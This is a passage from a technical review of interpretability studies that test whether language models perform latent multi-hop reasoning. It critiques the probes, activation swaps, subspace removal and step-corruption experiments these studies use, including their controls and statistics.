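They also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the word "Imagine", seven layers at a time. They detected important information moving between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases, using either this test or one of two ways of reading the hidden states at the end of the prompt. But blocking attention to "Imagine" cuts off information about both the song title and John Lennon, so a changed answer doesn't show which of the two the answer depended on.

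### Shortcuts that imitate two hops

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the host country of the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so training text often mentions her together with the United States. A model could answer from that association without recalling the year. It could also ignore her name and give a country that often follows the prompt's last words, "in the country of".

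Biran and colleagues filtered out shortcuts by testing each model on incomplete questions. For example, they removed "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". Yang, Kassner and colleagues criticise the study for overlooking associations between subject and answer. This seems too harsh, because the second incomplete question tests for an association between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono". The test could still miss an association that the model uses only when it sees the complete, natural sentence.

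Yang, Kassner and colleagues instead looked for the association in training text. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers searched six public collections with about 4.8 billion documents in total. They discarded every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document under any of their known names. They also avoided subjects that give the bridge entity away, such as the University of Washington when the bridge entity is the United States. Their test set, SOCRATES, contains the 7,232 questions that remained from about 100,000 candidates.

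Latent composability is a model's success rate on questions for which it knows both facts separately. The measure excludes answers in which the model writes the bridge entity first, and questions whose answers it may be able to guess without the subject.

Results across 41 models depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. Without a written chain of thought, the best models reached over 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only about 6% when it was a year. Writing out a chain of thought made results much higher and more even. The models tested were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. But the difference between countries and years shows that a result for one type of fact doesn't carry over to another, even within the same model.

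The filter also left an uneven test set. The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 questions (96%) and a country in only 166. An overall average would therefore reflect almost only the year questions, and the 80% for countries comes from those 166 questions, most of which go from a university to its country and then to the national anthem or a numerical country code.

Removing shortcuts makes it more likely that a correct answer came from two hops, but it can't show how the model combined them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found evidence of two hops in the hidden states, where they detected the bridge entity more often for question types with higher latent composability.

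### Longer chains

If a model resolved hops one after another, each bridge entity would become readable in its hidden states before the entities that depend on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MQuAKE, a collection of two- to four-hop questions. It used Patchscopes on two older models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and kept only questions for which the model answered both the whole question and each of its hops correctly. The table gives the average first layer at which each entity became readable in Llama 3 8B, with the bridge entity read at the subject of the question and the answer at the end.

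| Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity and the answer became readable in the same order that Biran and colleagues found. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable even before the first bridge entity. Patchscopes readings from early layers can be noisy, but this reversal remained after Liu and colleagues filtered the output in two ways.

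One proposed explanation is that the model recalls many related facts at once, some of them directly from the words of the question, and later attention layers pick out the answer. Part of the effect might have a simpler explanation. By the end of a long question, the model has read several relations that narrow down the kind of answer. If four-hop questions often have common answers, such as a large country or a widely spoken language, Patchscopes may decode the answer early even if the model hasn't recalled the chain of facts leading to it. Comparing readings for questions with the same relations but different subjects would test this.

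An answer that a probe can read in early layers also may not affect the output. Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject, then copied single damaged activations into an undamaged run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, damage in the early layers at the end of the question had a larger effect than damage at the subject. In Llama 3, which answers more of these questions correctly, the same damage had a much smaller effect. So the answer that is readable early in Llama 3 may contribute little to the model's prediction.

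### A readable bridge entity without a second hop

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the uncertainty about training data by training an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every fact individually, but the two-hop questions it saw in training used only some of them. The researchers then tested it on new combinations.

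The model eventually learned to answer new questions if their second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, even if the first fact had not. Accuracy stayed near chance, however long training lasted, when the second fact had appeared only by itself.

The logit lens showed the bridge entity clearly by layer 5. To test whether later layers use it, the researchers replaced this hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact. In the earlier example, they would replace the hidden state for Stevie Wonder formed from "Superstition" with one formed from another of his songs. They also replaced the hidden state at the second relation, in case it already contained the answer. Early in training, the replacement usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model mostly still answered correctly, and this improvement coincided with its success on new combinations. Random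 noise in the same place did cause wrong answers, so the model wasn't just ignoring that position.

In the failed cases, the lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers could not look up the second fact from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to training. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into output, so the upper layers had not been trained to start from an entity that existed only as a hidden state. Extra training on that task helped, and so did an architecture that runs the same four layers twice, which lets the second hop use the layers that already hold the facts.

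This supports Biran and colleagues' explanation, in a model whose training the researchers controlled completely. Large pretrained models see facts in far more varied contexts, so they may fail less sharply or for other reasons. But a perfect probe for the bridge entity would have detected a successful first hop in the questions the small model got wrong.

### When the second hop depends on the first

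Suppose a probe reads "Stevie Wonder" from the hidden state at the end of "Superstition". This shows that the model has recalled him, but it may do so whenever the song title appears, regardless of the question. If "Lula" becomes readable ten layers later, the order is only weak evidence that the model used the first name to find the second, as with the 14 and the 7 in the Jayden problem, because it could have recalled both names from the title. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, therefore treats probe readings as evidence only of timing unless an intervention confirms them.

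To establish a dependency, researchers have to change the bridge entity in the model's hidden state and see the answer change to match. If they replace Stevie Wonder with Michael Jackson without changing the prompt, the answer should become Katherine, the name of Jackson's mother. Any other new answer is much weaker evidence, because damage to a hidden state can also disrupt the output.

The source of the replacement also matters, because a hidden state taken from the end of "the singer of 'Thriller'" contains information about the song as well as the singer, and the model might associate "Thriller" directly with Katherine. Taking the hidden state for Jackson from a sentence that mentions no song avoids this, as does changing only the part of the hidden state that represents the person.

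Anthropic's swap of Texas for California, which changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", is a result of this kind. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes another in a model that processes images and text. Shown a Canadian flag and asked for the administrative division that contains the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After the researchers changed the components related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica", so the change affected both the city and the region. The same type of change failed on a question about the capital's airport code. These examples show that such dependencies exist, but not how common they are.

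Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers had removed its knowledge of the first fact, so the bridge entity can't have been necessary for those answers.

Some studies nevertheless treat what a probe finds as the sign of two-hop reasoning. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its hidden states on questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" It counts the model as reasoning through Justin Bieber internally if a probe finds him at the subject of the question or at the same token in the first step of the written reasoning. This is practical for thousands of questions, but agreement between the text and the probe would show only that Justin Bieber is named in the text and can be decoded from the hidden states. Changing the intermediate entity in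 the hidden states for a random sample of questions would give an estimate of how often the model uses the entity the probe finds.

### StrategyQA and yes-or-no answers

Commonsense questions combine recalled facts in less regular ways. Answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires recalling two dates and comparing them, but the question mentions neither the dates nor the comparison. Hou and colleagues' science questions did not pose this difficulty because the input included the relevant statements.

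Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use StrategyQA, GSM8K and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write a chain of thought for each question and saved the hidden state of every token. They then inserted these hidden states, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a hidden state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They trained their probe to predict this label rather than a link between steps.

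On StrategyQA's 2,290 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.80 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so chance is 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among tokens at the same position. The real probes beat these by 0.28 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen, so their scores reflect more than a token's position in the chain.

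It is less clear what else the probes detect. Only 19% of the inserted states led Llama to the correct answer, although guessing between true and false would be right about half the time. Many of the failures were probably runs that gave no usable answer, which the researchers count as incorrect. If so, part of the probe's task was to distinguish states that lead the model to answer at all. In Qwen, 51% of the states led to the correct answer, and the probe was less successful.

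The second part of the study has a related problem with yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researchers averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed states, and turned the model's hidden state in the resulting direction before it answered. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 64% to 87% in Llama and from 69% to 92% in Qwen. With a written chain of thought, the models achieved 75% and 74%, respectively.

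But the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which states were recovering. When only two answers are possible, selecting states this way can give the model the answer. If the correct answer is "true", the recovering states are those that make the model output "true", and a direction built from them might only push the model towards "true", without containing anything about Aristotle or laptops. Averaging the directions across all StrategyQA questions brought no improvement, with accuracies of 45% and 68%. This would happen if pushes towards "true" and "false" cancelled out, but also if the directions held real content specific to each question. Selecting states by the correct answer is less of a problem on GSM8K, because its answers are numbers.

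The studies that have probed for links between reasoning steps used material other than StrategyQA, so none of them tests whether hidden states represent the dependencies between its unstated facts.

### What a test on StrategyQA would need

The gold graphs would have to include the background facts, such as the two dates in the Aristotle example. Another correct argument might use electricity instead of the dates, so a study should collect several graphs per question and accept a match with any of them. It should also test the model on each fact separately and leave out facts the model doesn't know, as the two-hop studies do.

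Each graph also needs some true facts that aren't part of the argument, such as "Aristotle taught Alexander the Great". Otherwise, a probe could succeed by recognising any statement about Aristotle, without distinguishing facts that support this conclusion from those the model merely associates with him.

Choosing which hidden states to probe is harder when the question leaves a fact unstated. If researchers append "Aristotle lived in the fourth century BC" to the question, as Zhong and colleagues do with steps, they can test whether the model represents where this fact fits, but they have also given the model the date. To test whether it recalls the date by itself, they would have to probe its hidden states on the question alone.

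The word "Aristotle" is a poor place to look for a fact specific to this question, because the model can't attend to later tokens. The hidden states there are the same whether the question goes on to mention a laptop or a stylus. If a probe can read a date there, that shows only that the model recalls it whenever the name appears after "Did". The hidden states at "laptop" and at the end of the question can reflect both Aristotle and the laptop. One could train a probe for the century on other people and inventions, then test it at these positions. The low scores for years in SOCRATES suggest that the probe might find little, though this comparison needs only a rough date.

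The two possible answers call for their own control. An intervention that damages the hidden states might turn "no" into "yes" simply because there is no other answer left. Researchers could instead ask two questions that rely on the same dates but have opposite answers:

- Could Aristotle have used a laptop? (no)
- Did Aristotle die before the first laptop appeared? (yes)

If researchers replace Aristotle's dates with those of someone alive today, the answers to the two questions should become "yes" and "no". An edit that generally pushed the model towards "yes" would get only one of them right. An edit that made the model answer at random would get both right a quarter of the time, or all four right about one time in sixteen if there were four such questions. As a further check, replacing Aristotle's dates with Plato's should leave all the answers unchanged.

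## Testing whether the model uses the structure a probe finds

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, both equal to a statement's depth, and the next layer uses only h₁. A probe that puts all its weight on h₂ predicts depth perfectly, but changing h₂ has no effect on the output. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a probe's training doesn't favour the ones that later layers use.

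Changing h₁ can also make it look as if the model uses the depth when it doesn't. If the next layer also uses h₁ to keep track of names, setting it to zero might spoil the answer even though the model never needed the depth. For a change in the output to count as evidence that the model uses the structure, it has to be the change the structure predicts, and parts of the solution that don't depend on the altered step should stay the same.

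In Liang and Pan's last two thought vectors, the intermediate result was still readable, but the answer didn't appear to rely on it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a less convincing example of readable but unused information. Gemma 2 9B had to name the next closing bracket in a sequence, with a written solution that kept count of the open brackets. A linear probe recovered the count with 82.0% accuracy, although the model got none of the answers right. But the probe read the hidden states at the end of each step, where the solution states the count, so it may have picked up a number the text had just given. The count also doesn't determine which kind of bracket comes next.

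### Graph F1 and correct answers

Zhong and colleagues first checked whether readable structure was associated with correct answers. They stopped each solution at 16 fixed lengths, from 0 to 8,192 tokens, and rebuilt the reasoning graph each time. In one version they appended the gold statements to the partial solution, and in the other they read the hidden states where the model had mentioned those statements itself.

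On ProofWriter, graph F1 started at similar levels in Qwen3-14B's correct and incorrect solutions, then rose in the correct ones and stayed nearly flat in the incorrect ones. F1 also rose more in larger models. It hardly changed in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, increased slightly in the 1.7-billion one, and started higher and kept rising in the 4-, 8- and 14-billion ones. The curves for GSM8K and the TACO programming problems were noisier but followed the same broad pattern.

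Comparing probe results on correct and incorrect solutions gives the weakest kind of evidence that models use the structure, and the comparison has two problems. First, an incorrect solution probably contains fewer statements from the gold proof, so a probe on appended statements gets less help from repetition. A probe on the model's own mentions can't recover the arrows of a statement the model never wrote, because that statement has no hidden state. Second, the incorrect solutions may come from harder problems with larger graphs. Running each problem many times and comparing its correct and incorrect runs would address this. The link Ye and colleagues found between probe readings and needless calculations on iGSM is also an association.

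Zhong and colleagues suggest that low or flat F1 helps to identify failed solutions. But calculating F1 requires a gold graph, which nobody has for a new problem. Subhnil and colleagues tested probes that don't need one. They counted an incorrect solution as lost from the first step after which the success rate of their Qwen3 restarts stayed at or below 10%. Some incorrect solutions were lost before the first step, some partway through, and some never.

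A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct missed many of these failures. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of the solutions lost partway as probably correct, compared with 47% of those never lost. Given one solution of each kind, it scored the one lost partway higher 76% of the time. A second probe, trained on the success rates from the restarts, did so 40% of the time. Both probes read the same layers, so the hidden states support either ranking, depending on how researchers build the probe. Neither ranking shows what the model does with the information. No single probe beat the rule based on solution length, which does well partly because the critical step usually comes late. Its median position is 70% of the way through the solution for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

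### Removing the probe's subspace

Dawes and colleagues removed the structure their probes had found and checked whether the model did worse. Their main task uses small binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. The nodes have random number labels, and the prompt includes a drawing of the tree. In one tree, the root is 5 and its children are 0 and 3. The children of 0 are 6 and 2, and the children of 3 are 4 and 1. The shortest path from 6 to 4 is:

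6 0 5 3 4

Nodes 6 and 4 are therefore four links apart, and the depths along the path, counted from the root, are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. In half of the 1,000 problems, the model must find a single path like this one. In the others, it must find a route through three nodes, such as from 6 to 2 and then to 5, which gives 6 0 2 0 5 and visits node 0 twice. The model writes out its reasoning and puts the path on the last line, where the researchers read the hidden state of each label.

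| Reasoning model | Paths exactly right | Squared error for distance | Correlation for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The distance probe's error falls as the models get better at the task, but the depth probe's correlation doesn't rise. The error could fall because the models represent the tree better, or just because position matches distance more closely in correct paths. Position could also explain why the distance probe still worked on deeper trees, where the depth probe's correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3.

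To remove the structure, the researchers combined the five directions of the distance probe with the one direction of the depth probe. At one layer, they subtracted the part of every hidden state that lies in this six-dimensional subspace:

x_new = x − HHᵀx

Here the columns of H are six perpendicular directions of length 1. As an example with a single direction, the hidden state (3, 4, 2) extends 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 units in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (0, 0, 2). A probe that reads only this direction would now give every node the same score.

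The researchers applied the change throughout the run, including while the model read the drawing, and used only problems it had originally solved. At layer 31 of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the top six principal components of the whole chain of thought. Removing the top six components of the node labels' hidden states lowered accuracy somewhat more. Those components are computed without any information about the tree, so the drop in accuracy can't show that the model's performance depended on tree structure in particular.

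Comparing the probe's subspace with a random six-dimensional one may overstate how important the probe's subspace is. The probes use only the main components, which hold most of the variance. In a model with 5,120 numbers per hidden state, a random six-dimensional subspace contains on average 6/5,120, or about 0.1%, of a hidden state's squared length, so removing it changes the hidden state very little. A fairer control would remove directions unrelated to the probe, chosen so that removing them changes the hidden states as much as removing the probe's subspace does.

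The output scores are also inconclusive. Setting the entire hidden state to zero reduced accuracy to zero, but it shifted the scores for the answer tokens less than removing the probe's six dimensions did, so a larger shift in scores evidently doesn't mean a larger drop in accuracy.

### Removal on GSM8K and HiBench

The same method gave very different results for the two 14-billion-parameter models on GSM8K. Dawes and colleagues report the results as percentages of the problems each model had originally solved, which correspond to the following counts.

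| What was removed | Reasoning model: newly wrong, out of 364 | Chat model: newly wrong, out of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 10 (2.75%) | 19 (6.23%) |
| Depth direction | 11 (3.02%) | 56 (18.36%) |
| Distance subspace | 20 (5.49%) | 103 (33.77%) |
| Depth and distance | 16 (4.40%) | 119 (39.02%) |

For the reasoning model, the evidence is a difference of ten problems, with 20 failures after removing distance and 10 after the random removal. If no problem failed under both, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. If the ten random failures were all among the twenty, the evidence would be much stronger, but the overlap isn't reported. Removing depth and distance together also did less harm than removing distance alone, which suggests that differences of a few problems are mostly noise.

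The chat model's loss of 103 problems is far too large to be due to chance. Removing distance did more damage than removing depth, even though distance was harder to read in this model. One reason may be that the distance subspace has five dimensions and the depth direction has one. Dawes and colleagues interpret the large effect as a sign that the chat model's computation is more fragile, rather than that the model represents the structure more strongly.

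Results on HiBench, a benchmark of tasks about hierarchies, were mixed. On one task, finding the common ancestor of nodes in a tree, the reasoning model originally solved 33 of 82 test problems. Judging by the percentages, it kept 17 of those correct answers and lost 16 after removal of the probe's subspace. It also solved 16 of the 49 problems it had originally missed, so its total was still 33. After removal of a random subspace, it kept 24 and gained 11, for a total of 35.

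Removing the subspace changed more answers on the common-ancestor task than the random removal did, but it corrected almost as many answers as it spoiled, so overall accuracy stayed close to the random control's. Accuracy should have fallen if the subspace had held information the model needed for the task. The probe had predicted depth very well on HiBench, with a correlation of 0.91 in a sample that included this task and one about leaf nodes. The leaf problems can't help explain the result because the model solved only 2 of the 83 before anything was removed.

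### Nudging hidden states towards the gold graph

Zhong and colleagues tried to improve the model's answers instead of damaging them. They took 121 ProofWriter problems that Qwen3-4B had answered incorrectly and kept the first 384 tokens of each solution. At layer 21, they selected the hidden states on the model's latest mention of each gold statement. They then calculated which direction of change would most quickly reduce the errors of the depth, distance and adjacency probes. The largest change they allowed was:

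change = −0.001 × ‖Z‖ × g/‖g‖

Z contains the selected hidden states, and g is the gradient of the combined probe loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The factor 0.001 limits the change to 0.1% of the hidden states' overall size. The researchers re-ran the partial solution with this change and let the model continue. In some conditions they repeated the procedure after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

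| Nudges | Correct in each of three replays, out of 121 | Total, out of 363 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 17, 15 | 47 |
| At 384 tokens | 21, 19, 23 | 63 |
| At 384 and 1,024 | 23, 26, 22 | 71 |
| At 384, 1,024 and 2,048 | 24, 25, 24 | 73 |

On another 121 problems, which the model had originally solved, the total was 332 without nudges and between 331 and 336 with them. The researchers chose the settings on separate development problems, so the gains don't come from picking the best setting on the test problems.

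If all 363 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two totals would be about 10, so the gain of 16 from a single nudge would be weak evidence and the gain of 26 from repeated nudges fairly strong. But the three replays of each problem share the same question and the same first 384 tokens, so the 26 extra successes could come from as few as nine problems. Still, every round of replays with nudges had more correct answers than any round without them. Comparing success rates problem by problem, and resampling whole problems to estimate the uncertainty, would show how far the gain is likely to extend to new problems.

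The study does not report results for a random nudge of the same size. The continuations already involve random sampling, so a random nudge this small would probably leave the total near 47. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

The researchers nudge only statements in the gold proof, so the nudge may help simply by marking which statements matter. Suppose a solution about whether Fiona is nice mentions both "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is kind", but only the first is in the gold proof. Only the first then gets a nudge. A more demanding control would be to nudge the same statements by the same amount towards a graph with the wrong arrows. If the model improved just as much, the arrows would not explain the gain.

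Even if only the correct graph helped, researchers would have needed to know the correct proof to calculate the nudge. The result would show that the model responds to information about the proof when someone supplies it, but not that its own successful solutions rely on that information. Removing the information is a better way to test for such reliance, provided the controls are adequate.

### Changing a written step

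Researchers can also change the text instead of the hidden states. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions with correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the Jayden solution, they might change Ernesto's future age from 14 to 18. If the model continues with half of 18 and answers 6, it has carried the error forward. If it writes that Jayden will be 7 and answers 4, it has bypassed the error. It might also write that 11 + 3 is 14 and correct the error.

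The table shows how Gemma 2 9B responded on GSM8K, on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and on BIG-Bench Hard.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without corruption | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable, because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong. A language model decided whether each recovered solution had bypassed or corrected the error, and rewording its instructions changed the share it called bypassed from 4.0% to 89.2%. Even the last column is probably too high for BIG-Bench Hard, because two people re-examined 35 solutions counted as carrying the error forward and classified 40% of them as bypassed. In a random sample, they classified 0% of solutions on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU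 and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard as carrying the error forward, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

Jia and Mu attribute the differences mainly to how difficult a task is for the model. Changing numbers had little effect on GSM8K, but 64.5% of the solutions to the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard carried the error forward. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate on all three benchmarks, carried errors forward more often.

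So on GSM8K, a gold graph often contains arrows from written steps that Gemma doesn't need. Gemma's hidden states may still contain the dependency. The question about Jayden is still in the input, so the model can recalculate the 14 and halve it, and the 7 then depends on the recalculated 14 instead of the one in the text. The experiment also records only how the model recovers and whether the final answer is right, not which later steps the corruption affects.

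*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also corrupts a step and cuts off the rest, but has the model answer immediately. It measures how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the best wrong one, and reports the loss:

loss = (clean lead − corrupted lead) / |clean lead| × 100%

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. For Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, the average loss was 61.5%, although Jia and Mu found that the same model carried only 3.9% of errors forward on this benchmark. The two results are compatible, because a model that has to answer immediately can't redo the calculation. But some of the 61.5% may come from deleting the later steps rather than from the mistake. Cutting the solution at the same point without corrupting it would show how much of the loss comes from the deletion.

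Gemma's score on PrOntoQA, a set of simple deduction puzzles, was −52.5%, so the correct answer's lead increased when a step was wrong and the rest was missing. Its accuracy was 99.0%. The model evidently found the answer without using the written deduction, which if anything hindered it.

The study's main conclusion is that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a solution and then decays, but the peaks in its results table range from 63% to 100%. On PrOntoQA, influence peaked at the last step for two of the three models, so it could not decay afterward. Jia and Mu found that errors a quarter of the way through had the most influence and errors three-quarters through had the least. In their test, an early error has more later steps to affect, whereas in a test where the model answers immediately, a late error may put a wrong number in the position from which the model takes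 its result.

### Readable behaviour that researchers can't control

Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict whether Gemma would bypass, correct or carry forward an error. The best probe was 75.3% accurate, compared with about 67% for always choosing the most common outcome. To test whether this signal controlled the outcome, they modified the hidden states at layer 21 by adding the direction for carrying errors forward, at various strengths. The outcome changed in none of 726 runs that had bypassed the error, and nearly all the runs that had carried it forward continued to do so. Adding random directions gave the same result.

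Intervening on eight directions at once had more effect. At the strongest setting, 14 of 57 runs that had carried the error forward now gave a correct answer (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 37%). Runs that had bypassed the error were still almost impossible to change. Subhnil and colleagues summarise a similar result by Yuan and colleagues (2026), who could use a probe to read whether several models' answers were correct but did not consistently raise accuracy by steering along the probe's direction. Yuan and colleagues interpreted the probe's output as a diagnostic signal.

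Steering may fail because the model uses the information in a form that adding a fixed direction doesn't change, so these failures don't prove that the model ignores what the probes read. But they mean that probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering along the probe's direction will work.

### Changing one step and checking the others

The most convincing test would change the model's representation of one step and check every other step, not just the final answer. Suppose a school buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and 2 boxes of 9 pencils, and divides all the items equally among 3 classes. The solution calculates, in order, the number of pens, the number of pencils, the total, and each class's share. We can use the gold graph to predict exactly how changing one step should affect the others.

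| Change to the hidden states | Pens | Pencils | Total | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 18 | 42 | 14 |
| Pens become 30 | 30 | 18 | 48 | 16 |
| Pencils become 27 | 24 | 27 | 51 | 17 |

When researchers change the pens, the total must become 48 specifically, and the pencils must remain 18. General damage to the hidden states would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California meets the first requirement. The reported results of the removal and steering experiments on reasoning graphs don't show whether unrelated steps stayed the same.

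A model that has already written the number of pens can't change it, so if that number stays at 24 when researchers alter the number of pencils, this isn't evidence that the model treats the two as independent. Researchers should therefore also use solutions that calculate the pencils first, so that they can compare later steps that depend on the altered step with later steps that don't.

To test whether one step depends directly on another, researchers have to hold the steps between them fixed. Changing the number of pens to 30 while keeping the total at 42 should leave each class's share at 14, since the share depends on the pens only through the total. In the Fiona proof, "Fiona is green" directly supports "Fiona is nice", so removing "green" while keeping "red" should stop the model from concluding that Fiona is nice.

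The written text makes these edits difficult. If researchers change the hidden states on "There are 24 pens" at a single layer, the model may recover the 24 from the text at other layers. If they replace the hidden states at every layer, they have more or less edited the text, so the experiment becomes another test of written steps. They could avoid this by having the model answer without writing any steps and using probes to read the intermediate values, but that restricts the test to problems the model can solve without writing steps.

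Swapping numbers tests whether the model uses one result to compute another, while the probes for depth, distance and adjacency read where a step fits in the graph. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers need a second version of the problem, in which the school divides only the pens among the classes. The numbers are the same, but each class's share now depends directly on the pens and is 8 instead of 14. Researchers could run the original problem and change the model's hidden states just enough for the adjacency probe to give the scores it gives on the second version. If the answer changed to 8, that would indicate that the information the probe reads helps determine which quantities the model combines.

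If only swapping the full hidden states produced the 8, the model would be using the dependency, but probably not in the form the probe reads. If neither change worked, the information might also be stored at positions the researchers hadn't changed.
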